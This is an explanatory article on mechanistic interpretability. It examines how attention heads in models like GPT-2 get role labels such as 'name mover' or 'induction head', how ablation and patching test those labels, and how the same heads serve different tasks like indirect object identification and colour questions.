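# Model Components That Play More Than One Role, and the Limits of Naming Them by a Single Function

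## The parts of a language model and how they get their names

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what each part of a trained neural network computes and how the results combine into an answer. Researchers in the field have named many parts of language models after a job each one seemed to do. An "induction head" continues repeated sequences, a "name mover head" copies a name to the place where the model uses it, and a "successor head" produces the next item in an ordered series, such as Tuesday after Monday.

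A role label is a name that assigns one function to a part of a model. Role labels make papers readable, and the field would probably struggle without them. But the evidence for a label usually comes from one kind of text, while the part runs on every text the model processes. Several well-studied parts do something else on other inputs or serve a different purpose in another task, so conclusions based on their labels can be wrong.

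Most of the vocabulary comes from papers published from 2021 to 2023 about models that are very small by 2026 standards. Researchers still use the terms, and often the same models.

### Residual stream, attention heads, MLP blocks

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model predicts "Mary". It makes that prediction at the last word, "to", so information about the name has to get there from near the start of the sentence. The example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The study gave the field many of its role labels.

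GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all language models since. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 9. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

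Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position *i*, a head computes weights *Aᵢⱼ* over the positions *j* up to and including *i*. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then transforms the vector *xⱼ* at each source position with a fixed matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

output at position *i* = Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ* · W_OV · *xⱼ*

Elhage and colleagues split this computation into two halves. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head attends. It produces the weights by comparing a query made from the vector at *i* with a key made from the vector at each *j*. The OV circuit (for output and value) is the matrix W_OV, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. One can freeze the weights and study the OV half alone, or the reverse. The split helps in interpreting role labels because many of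 them describe only one half. For example, "previous token head" describes where a head attends but not what it writes.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and all the heads add to the same stream. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on every position separately. The block consists of neurons, each of which computes a number from the vector at its position and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to that number. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding them. Role labels therefore apply mostly to attention heads, the smaller and more tractable part of the model.

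Neurons also far outnumber the dimensions of the stream. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 neurons for every dimension. This is one reason many researchers expect superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions and spreads each feature over several of them. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one concept. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found one that is present in the model's representations of "2", "32", "February" and "second". They found it with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time.

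### Switching a part off or swapping its contents

A plot of attention weights can suggest what an attention head does, and researchers now test the suggestion by intervening on the head. For a while, they took these plots, which are easy to make, as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that this ended after experiments in 2019 drastically changed attention patterns without changing a model's predictions.

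Ablation removes a component's output to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Kadem and Zheng trace its use on attention heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed little. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues preferred it because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average output. The choice of reference set affects what information the average keeps. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a head outputs some name but not which one.

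Activation patching is more selective. An activation is a component's output on a given input, and patching replaces it with the same component's output on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation pasted in, and check whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that activation carries information about the landmark. The method does not detect components that respond equally to both prompts, for instance because both are English sentences about a location. It is still a central tool of the field, although *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one site at a time misses some interactions.

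Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes the signal only along chosen connections, such as the one from one head to another head's query. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

A researcher can use these tools to look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce some behaviour. In the standard terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", the word instead means one half of a single head. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John".

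### The induction head and its score

"Induction head" is the best-known role label. Elhage and colleagues found the first examples in two-layer transformers with no MLP blocks. When the text has the form [A][B]…[A], the head raises the logit of B, the token that followed A earlier. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat".

The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. A previous token head first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also holds information about "cat". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query that matches this information. It therefore attends to "sat", and its OV circuit copies "sat" towards the output. This works whatever words A and B are, so the head can continue even a repeated sequence of random tokens.

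Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a definition that works for larger models. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying), with a score for each property.

The prefix-matching score is often called the induction score. To compute it, researchers draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times and put a start marker in front. For a token at position *t* in a later repeat, the previous occurrence is at *t* − 25 and the token after that occurrence is at *t* − 24. The score is the head's average attention from each *t* to *t* − 24 and the corresponding positions in any earlier repeats, over ten such sequences. A score near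 1 means that almost all the head's attention goes to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, as induction requires.

The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much of an attention head's increase to the logits goes to the attended token. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that repeats text verbatim scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying.

The definition of an induction head covers only its behaviour, so heads that use different mechanisms can share the name. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

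Heads that fit the definition do matter for prediction. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of zeroing all the induction heads at once in each of three models. On synthetic token sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference.

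### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues called their task indirect object identification (IOI). In the main clause, "John gave a drink to Mary", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, which the model should supply. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

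One way to solve the task is to list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found follows this recipe fairly closely:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads do the same job by another route. They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", with the help of previous token heads that have already marked "went" as the word that follows "John".
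2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. What they write there changes the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. With "John" inhibited, most of their attention falls on "Mary", and the logit of "Mary" goes up.
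4. Negative name mover heads attend to names as well, but lower the logit of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the prediction and limits the cost of confident mistakes.

The researchers were surprised to find a further class. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight strongest of these backup name mover heads. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference when mean ablation removes all the other heads. It includes only attention heads, but the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are removed, and the role of those blocks remained unexplained.

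The researchers worked backwards from the output to the input. Path patching to the logits showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) push towards the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 push against it. The first three put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The researchers guessed that these three heads, the name movers, copy names. They tested this on the OV circuit by checking whether a name would be among a head's top five outputs if the head attended fully to it. This was true more than 95% of the time for the name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Path patching to the name movers' queries then revealed the four S-inhibition heads, and patching one step further back revealed the duplicate token and induction heads.

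Some of the seven names have more evidence behind them than others. A causal effect, an attention pattern and a test of the OV circuit all support the name "name mover". Wang and colleagues say they skipped further checks on the duplicate token heads for lack of time.

Two heads were named induction heads because they had the right attention pattern and passed the standard test on random tokens. Induction heads were originally described as promoting the next token, but in this circuit their output instead gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". When the researchers patched in outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with altered position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell by less than 8% as much.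 The name is therefore misleading about what these heads contribute to this task, even though they passed the test for it.

### More names

IOI became a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it, along with the head names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the circuit again in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They shorten the head names to "mover heads" and "inhibition heads", which makes both labels much broader. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, a broader label.

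The list of named attention heads kept growing. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys these heads and sorts them by four stages borrowed from accounts of human thinking, from recalling knowledge to preparing an answer. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adds another class of head, and *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) collects short descriptions of head types from earlier work.

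| Head type | What the label claims | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token head | Attends to the token just before the current one | Olsson and colleagues |
| Backup name mover head | Copies the right name once the regular name movers are gone | Wang and colleagues |
| Content gatherer head | Brings information about what a question asks to the final position | Merullo and colleagues |
| Successor head | Turns an item in an ordered series into the next one | Gould and colleagues |
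| Copy suppression head | Lowers the logit of a predicted token that already occurs in the text | McDougall and colleagues |
| Multigram head | Completes memorised token sequences and bracket pairs | *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* |
| Rare words head | Picks out infrequent tokens | *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* |
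| Syntactic head | Picks out grammatical parts such as subjects and objects | *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* |
| Truthfulness head | Helps to keep answers factually accurate | *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* |

### How a name usually arises

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, criticise the common procedure for naming attention heads. Researchers choose a task or a set of inputs and find the heads that matter for it, by ablation, by a search for circuits or sometimes on a hunch. They then study how those heads behave, mostly where they attend, and name them after the task or the pattern. Cho and colleagues object that this produces an ever-growing dictionary of separate entries, with little to show how one head relates to another.

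Some labels come from a test on the model's weights. Gould and colleagues, for example, call a head a successor head if it maps more than half the items in eight kinds of series (numbers, days, months, letters and so on) to their successors. But researchers usually start from a task and name a component for what it does there, so the name rests on a narrow sample of inputs. The IOI sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Even the copying test on the name movers used only names, so it could not show whether these heads copy only names or any word they attend to. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold only for the prompts in the experiment. The label "name mover head" describes what a head does on a few templates in which one person gives something to another, but the same head also runs on source code, recipes and every other kind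 of text that GPT-2 small processes.

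## What a role label claims and five ways it can be wrong

Anyone who calls head 9.9 of GPT-2 small a name mover makes three claims. The first is that the head attends to a name and copies it. This is its operation, what it computes from its inputs whatever the task. The second is that the head raises the logit of that name. This is its direct effect, the change it makes to the logits without the help of later components. The third is that the head supplies the indirect object. This is its contribution, what its output does for the model's answer in a given task. All three claims are true in the sentences about John and Mary, so the experiments gave no reason to separate them.

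### The same operation can help or hurt

A hypothetical head always attends to the first colour word in the text and adds 2 to that word's logit. Given "The car is red and the van is blue. The car is", it supports the right answer, and removing it would lower the logit difference by 2. If the prompt ends with "The van is" instead, the head still attends to "red" and adds 2 to its logit, but "red" is now wrong, so removing the head would raise the logit difference by 2. The head's operation and its direct effect on "red" are the same in both prompts, but its contribution to the logit difference changes from +2 to −2.

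The usual way of measuring direct effects can hide this. Leaving aside a rescaling of the residual stream just before the output, a head that writes the vector *c* at the last position changes the logit difference by

*c* · (*u*_right − *u*_wrong)

where *u* is the direction that the output layer uses to score a given token. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, screens attention heads with this measure. The task enters the formula only through the choice of the right and the wrong token. Swap them and the sign flips, although *c* is unchanged. A direct effect on the logit difference therefore already depends on the task, unlike a direct effect on the logit of one fixed token.

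A head's contribution also includes what later components do with its output. The S-inhibition heads, for example, work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) shows that this part of the contribution can vary even when the change in a head's output is held constant. The prompts list the links between points with made-up names, then ask whether two particular links are both present. If the second link exists, the first one decides the answer. If the second is missing, the answer is no whether or not the first exists. Mohapatra and Bassett added the same vector to one head's output in both situations, using versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on such questions. The mean squared response of a later head was larger when the first link mattered than when it did not, by a factor of 1.40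 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen.

Mohapatra and Bassett distinguish a head's influence on later components from its importance for the answer, which they measure by mean ablation. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, when only the question changed, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled, while its influence on the residual stream further on fell. In four other models, the pattern of influence shifted more between tasks than the pattern of importance did. However, a single site in the residual stream made up nearly all of the importance measure, which weakens the comparison, and the result was mixed for the attention heads alone.

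### What kind of function a label names

Philosophers of biology have long disputed what it means to say that the heart's function is to pump blood, given that the heart also makes a noise. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) ties functions to explanations. Part *x* has the function of doing F in system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* does G, if *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis adequately explains G partly by citing that ability. The standard explanation of circulation cites the heart's pumping but not its noise.

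Most head labels name functions in this sense, since each refers to a step in the explanation of some capacity, such as indirect object identification. The definition allows a part to have several functions. In Cummins's example, an assembly line makes several products, and a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product but be that worker's function for another. Similarly, an attention head has a function for each capacity that can't be explained without citing it. A label that leaves out the capacity is incomplete, and it is a mistake to read it as the head's only function.

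Cummins's paper points out that a part can have a function without being necessary. The left kidney removes waste from the blood even though the right one could manage alone. Similarly, name movers have a function even though backup heads can replace them. Cummins also holds that an analysis explains more when the abilities it cites are simpler than the capacity being explained and different in kind from it. The label "truthfulness head" does poorly by this standard, because the ability it assigns to one head is more or less the capacity that needed explaining.

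The rival view defines function by history. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a broader historical definition and argues that it handles malfunction better than Cummins's does. On Millikan's definition, pumping is still the function of a diseased heart that cannot pump, whereas Cummins's definition requires the ability to pump. Cummins, in turn, cites the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. It also occurs in marine species that have no excess water to expel, so its presence there needs some other explanation.

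In a neural network, training is an obvious candidate for the counterpart of natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) identifies the function of a configuration of weights with its role in reducing the training loss, the measure of the model's prediction errors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more cautious about whether training is the relevant kind of selection. Even if it is, training adjusts weights for their effect on the loss over an enormous body of text, so evidence about a function in this sense would have to come from that text, not from a few sentence templates. Saying that a head "misfires" on an unusual prompt therefore implies a proper function that the experiment behind the label did not establish. In another paper, Millikan calls it pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function and treats both notions as useful.

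Neuroscientists have had similar trouble naming brain regions by a single function. Broca's area, long associated with language, is also active when people prepare movements, recognise actions or imagine human motion. Anderson's *Neural reuse* (2010) reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, mathematics and emotion, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in tasks from nine of them. Anderson proposes that each region has a fixed low-level "working" that the brain puts to many high-level "uses", depending on which other regions are active with it. This distinction is close to the one between operation and contribution.

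The imaging data show that a brain region is active in many tasks, but not that it computes the same thing each time, so the claim that it has one fixed function remains a hypothesis. A commentary, *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), also expresses doubt that reuse is a fundamental principle of the brain and suggests that unrelated causes happen to produce similar results. Researchers who study language models can check the fixed-function hypothesis more directly, since they can read an attention head's weights and record its exact output on any input.

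### Five failures

The imaginary colour head is an example of changed contribution, where one operation contributes differently in different tasks. A researcher who had seen it only in questions about the van might call it an "error head", but that label would be false for every question about the car.

A polysemantic component performs several unrelated operations, depending on the input. Suppose a head attends from a closing bracket to the opening one in source code, and from a surname to the first name in news reports. The label "bracket head" correctly describes what it does in code but leaves out what it does in news reports. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a real head of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The head measures line width but also links the parts of split-up years and long words.

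It is hard to say how common such heads are. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts attention from all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the kind of token it lands on, excluding "sinks", the tokens that absorb attention when a head has nothing to read. For the median head, the largest category held less than a quarter of the remaining attention. That is a lot of mixing, but a head that only copies whatever earlier components have marked would also look mixed by this measure.

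A name is too narrow when it covers only some of the inputs on which the component performs the same operation. For example, a researcher might test an attention head only on French text, find that it attends from each verb to its subject, and call it a "French verb head." That name is too narrow if the head does the same in German.

A label can also be too broad, covering components that behave differently. "Punctuation head" would fit two heads that both attend to the last full stop, even if one copies information about the sentence and the other writes almost nothing. Wang (2026) reports a case among candidate function-vector heads, a label for heads whose combined output can make a model perform a task when researchers insert it into another prompt. In three small Pythia models, some of these heads ("writers") supported the right answer and others ("cancellers") opposed it. The models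 had to infer from four examples whether a pair of digits belonged to class A or B. In one setting, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. Testing the heads only as a group would have suggested that they did nothing. However, the models chose the right one of two answers only 55 to 61% of the time, so the result comes from tasks they could barely do.

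The remaining failure is a spread function, which several components carry out together and none carries out alone. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, which would otherwise trail the top wrong answer by 2.5. Removing any one of the five leaves the answer unchanged, removing three makes it wrong, and none of them is "the answer head". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar but much larger case in a model that learns rare labels from examples in its prompt. Part of the early layers' contribution was the sum of about six hundred effects, each of a few thousandths. Extending the set of named heads to 79 did not capture this part.

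| Failure | What experiments would show |
|---|---|
| Changed contribution | One rule predicts where the component attends and what it writes in both tasks, but removing it hurts the answer in one task and helps or does nothing in the other |
| Polysemantic component | No single rule covers both behaviours, and researchers can disable one without affecting the other |
| Name too narrow | Outside the inputs that the name mentions, the component follows the same rule as inside them |
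| Name too broad | Components with the same name write different things, or removing them has opposite effects in the same task |
| Spread function | Removing any one component barely matters and no single one is enough, but removing many together destroys the behaviour |

Ablation alone often cannot distinguish between these possibilities. When Wang took a group of cancellers from one of the digit tasks and removed them while the model was producing antonyms, the logit of the correct antonym fell by 1.56, which means the group had been supporting the right answer instead of opposing it. "Canceller" is clearly the wrong name for these heads in the antonym task, but the drop is equally consistent with a changed contribution and with polysemantic heads. Determining which is correct requires examining what the heads read and write in both tasks.

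### Is copying a name the same operation as copying a colour?

Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, mostly the same mover heads copy names in one task and colours in another. The label "name mover" is too narrow if the heads perform the same operation in both tasks, and the heads are polysemantic if they perform two different ones.

The OV circuit is easier to check than the QK circuit. If the same OV matrix turns attention to "Mary" into a higher logit for "Mary", and attention to "red" into a higher logit for "red", then the head writes by one rule. It may attend by one rule or two. Earlier components might mark both names and colours as candidate answers, in which case the head only needs to detect that mark. Or the head might respond to one feature for names and an unrelated one for colours, in which case it has two rules for attending that share an OV circuit.

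Luger and colleagues met this problem with a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had named for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, the head also contributed to sentiment classification and dialogue. Its OV circuit copied every time, but the features its QK circuit matched in one kind of text did not overlap with those in another. The researchers then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that features for other kinds of relevant content ended up nearby, even though these features are almost unrelated in the residual stream. When they ran the same test on the years behaviour of the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one operation, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description of it precise enough to test on every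 example.

By the same reasoning, copying names and copying colours count as one operation if the head's own weights treat the two kinds of candidate alike. That operation can still be divided more finely. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits name mover 9.6 of GPT-2 small into separate directions in its weights, one of which responds positively to people and things and negatively to words for actions. But these directions work together on the same task, so they do not make the head polysemantic in the way that handling both brackets and surnames would. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that the best one depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. Someone who wants to stop a model from copying names needs to know whether the change would also stop it from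 copying colours, which an experiment can test.

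## The same attention heads in two different tasks

Merullo and colleagues compared two whole circuits and found that mostly the same mover heads copy names and colours. By 2023, researchers had traced a handful of circuits, each for a single narrow task, and it was unclear whether this work would lead to a broader understanding of language models. If a model solved every task in a different way, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the IOI circuit in a task that doesn't involve names.

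### The Colored Objects task

The researchers adapted the Colored Objects task from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt starts with a solved example of the same kind of question, so that the model answers with a colour word. It then lists three household objects with their colours, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of one of them. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts from 17 objects and eight colours.

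Both this task and IOI require a model to select one of several candidates in the text and copy it, though the two tasks look quite different. The researchers chose the task after noticing this similarity, so the amount of reuse they found is a poor guide to how much two randomly chosen tasks would share.

GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads in 24 layers, and repeated the IOI analysis on it. The larger model ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, and its circuit contained the same classes of heads. In both models, negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. In GPT-2 small this is the right name, so they hurt performance. The only active negative mover in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, helps because it attends to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In path patching,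 it was the most important head for IOI.

On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time, while random guessing among the three colours in the list would have scored 33%. It always answered with one of those three colours, so its difficulty was in choosing the right one.

### The two circuits step by step

The researchers traced both circuits backwards from the output with path patching. The circuits have the same three stages and differ mainly in the middle one.

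| Stage | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads link the second "John" to the first | Mostly the same heads link the second "pencil" to the first |
| Steering the mover heads | Three inhibition heads turn them away from "John" | Three content gatherer heads turn them towards the pencil's colour |
| Writing the answer | Mover heads copy the other name, and a negative mover head lowers the logit of "John" | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour, and the negative mover head has little effect |

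Two of the mover heads, 15.14 and 16.15, accounted for 28% and 13% of the logit difference on Colored Objects. Both also matter in IOI, although head 18.5 is more important there. In each task, the more these heads attended to a candidate word, the more they raised its logit.

The content gatherer heads attend from the last position to the question, mostly to the object's name and the word "color". To check that these heads carry information about which object is being asked about, the researchers blocked their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

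The duplicate token and induction heads do the same thing in both tasks, but the model uses their output in opposite ways. It avoids the repeated word in IOI, but in Colored Objects it uses the repeated word to locate the right colour, which is next to the first "pencil". The label "duplicate token head" is correct for both tasks because it names only the operation. A label like "repeated-name suppressor" would have fitted the IOI results just as well but been wrong about Colored Objects. Ablation would probably not have exposed the mistake, because these heads help with the answer in both tasks.

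The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects, but they attend to all the colours in the list, right and wrong, and to the answer of the solved example. Patching these heads raised the logit difference by 1 to 3%, so they had been doing slight harm. Their contribution seems to change from essential in IOI to mildly harmful in Colored Objects. They may also be following a slightly different rule, since in IOI they depend on a repetition to find their target, whereas in Colored Objects they attended to colours that the prompt had not repeated.

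Head 19.1 seems to have been mostly idle. It used the first token of the prompt as an attention sink, and the colours in the list typically got less than 5% of its attention.

### What the overlap of 78% means

Keeping the most important 2% of heads at each stage of path patching gave 32 heads that belonged to at least one circuit. Of these, 25 (78%) belonged to both. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which belong only to the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherer heads, which belong only to the Colored Objects circuit.

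The percentage of overlap depends on how one calculates it. The 25 shared heads are 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit. This overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. Still, Merullo and colleagues say that measuring overlap is a hard problem they have not solved. There is no agreed rule for how important a head must be to belong to a circuit, and a simple count gives a minor head the same weight as a crucial one.

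Later work shows that counting shared parts can be misleading. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically generated circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the parts in the hand-made one but reproduced none of the model's performance. A few missing parts can evidently matter more than all the shared ones. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies a stricter test when comparing sycophancy and lying. A head counts as shared only if it ranks among the strongest in both tasks and writes in a similar direction in both, with each criterion judged against chance.

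Merullo and colleagues compared two further tasks to see whether any two circuits would overlap this much. In one, GPT-2 Medium had to supply a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732. Of the 18 components in that circuit, four also appeared in the Colored Objects circuit and three in the IOI circuit. In the other, the model had to name a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in that circuit, all mover heads, appeared in both earlier circuits.

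In the capitals task, the label "mover head" is also too narrow if it means a head that copies the word it attends to. After "The capital of France is", these heads attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", a word that does not occur in the prompt. Early MLP blocks have already added information about the country at the "France" position, and the heads extract part of it.

Reuse of the same heads was less clear in larger models. In a preliminary check, the researchers listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists, and GPT-2 XL had none. Four of GPT-2 XL's ten IOI heads still behaved as mover heads on Colored Objects, and a fifth as a negative mover head, but their effects were too small to make the list for that task. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths to the same result, so two similar tasks can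 use similar steps without using the same components.

### Repairing one circuit with parts of the other

The study's strongest evidence comes from an intervention on GPT-2 Medium, which kept choosing wrong colours from the list in the Colored Objects task. In IOI, the inhibition heads prevent this kind of error. To make four heads behave on Colored Objects as they do in IOI, the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention at the last position equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 gave 78.1%.

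These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the heads attend to the wrong ones, so the intervention is not a way to improve a model in use. Head 19.1's contribution is also unsurprising, since lowering the logits of wrong answers raises accuracy.

The change in the mover heads is more informative. If the heads work as they do in the IOI circuit, then when the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours, the mover heads should attend to those colours less and contribute more to the right answer. On the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, while their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads that the researchers had not altered, those with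 the largest direct effect beforehand tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69). One inhibition head, 12.3, also affects the logits directly, but not by enough to explain the improvement.

The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names. This is better evidence of a reusable mechanism than the count of shared heads, because it tests how the parts interact. But GPT-2 Medium's low accuracy on Colored Objects suggests that it doesn't use the mechanism well without intervention. The researchers guess that the inhibition heads run before the model has fully identified which object the question is about, since the content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

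A follow-up paper, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), examined what the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass to mover head 9.9. Most of the signal from each inhibition head travelled along one or two directions in the residual stream. Scaling a vector along one such direction could switch the mover head's attention between the first and second names in the sentence, whatever the names were. The signal encodes a position in a list, which would explain why it can work for other kinds of words.

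The follow-up also found that, in ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. For example, they attended from a comma to the items before it. This supports the broader label "inhibition head" over "S-inhibition head". In a new task, the prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and GPT-2 small had to supply the missing one. With three objects, the researchers raised accuracy from 64% to 86% by setting the inhibition signal to suit the position of the right answer, which they had to know beforehand, as in the earlier intervention.

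### Sequences, string edits and sums

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared much more similar tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue a series of numerals, number words or months embedded in short sentences, such as a list of people and the months of their birth. Four attention heads were important in all three circuits. Removing any one of them reduced the logit difference by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task.

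Lan and colleagues propose that head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a series, head 7.11 brings this information to the last position, and head 9.1, a successor head, promotes the next item. The task also depends on the MLP block in layer 9. In most prompts, the right answer became the model's leading prediction only after this block, and removing it reduced the logit difference by more than 90%. Head 7.11 also shows the attention pattern of a previous token head, so two labels fit it.

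The researchers found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model from Meta. When they removed the heads in any one of the three circuits, the model failed on 92 to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing random sets of heads made it fail on 20 to 33%. Arithmetic may well use the same steps as counting, but removing these heads would also cause such failures if they did something more basic that both kinds of prompt need.

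In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) went further and tried to combine circuits. They trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for a small set of activations that could reproduce the model's output. Most pairs of circuits shared 20 to 30% of their combined parts. The copying circuit was the smallest, and most of it was also in the other circuits. The circuit for writing a string twice could also copy strings with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not write them twice.

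Merging two circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the circuit for writing a string twice nor the one for reversing it could copy a string and double its last symbol, but the merged circuit did this 78% of the time. Merging could also reduce accuracy. The reversing circuit was 96% accurate at reversing strings, and adding the parts of the swapping circuit cut this to 45%.

Circuits that shared more parts did not always work better on each other's operations. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared 36 to 42% of their parts, yet they transferred to other operations less well than most circuits did. The model also learned only these operations, many of which can be built from one another, so this much overlap is less likely in a general language model.

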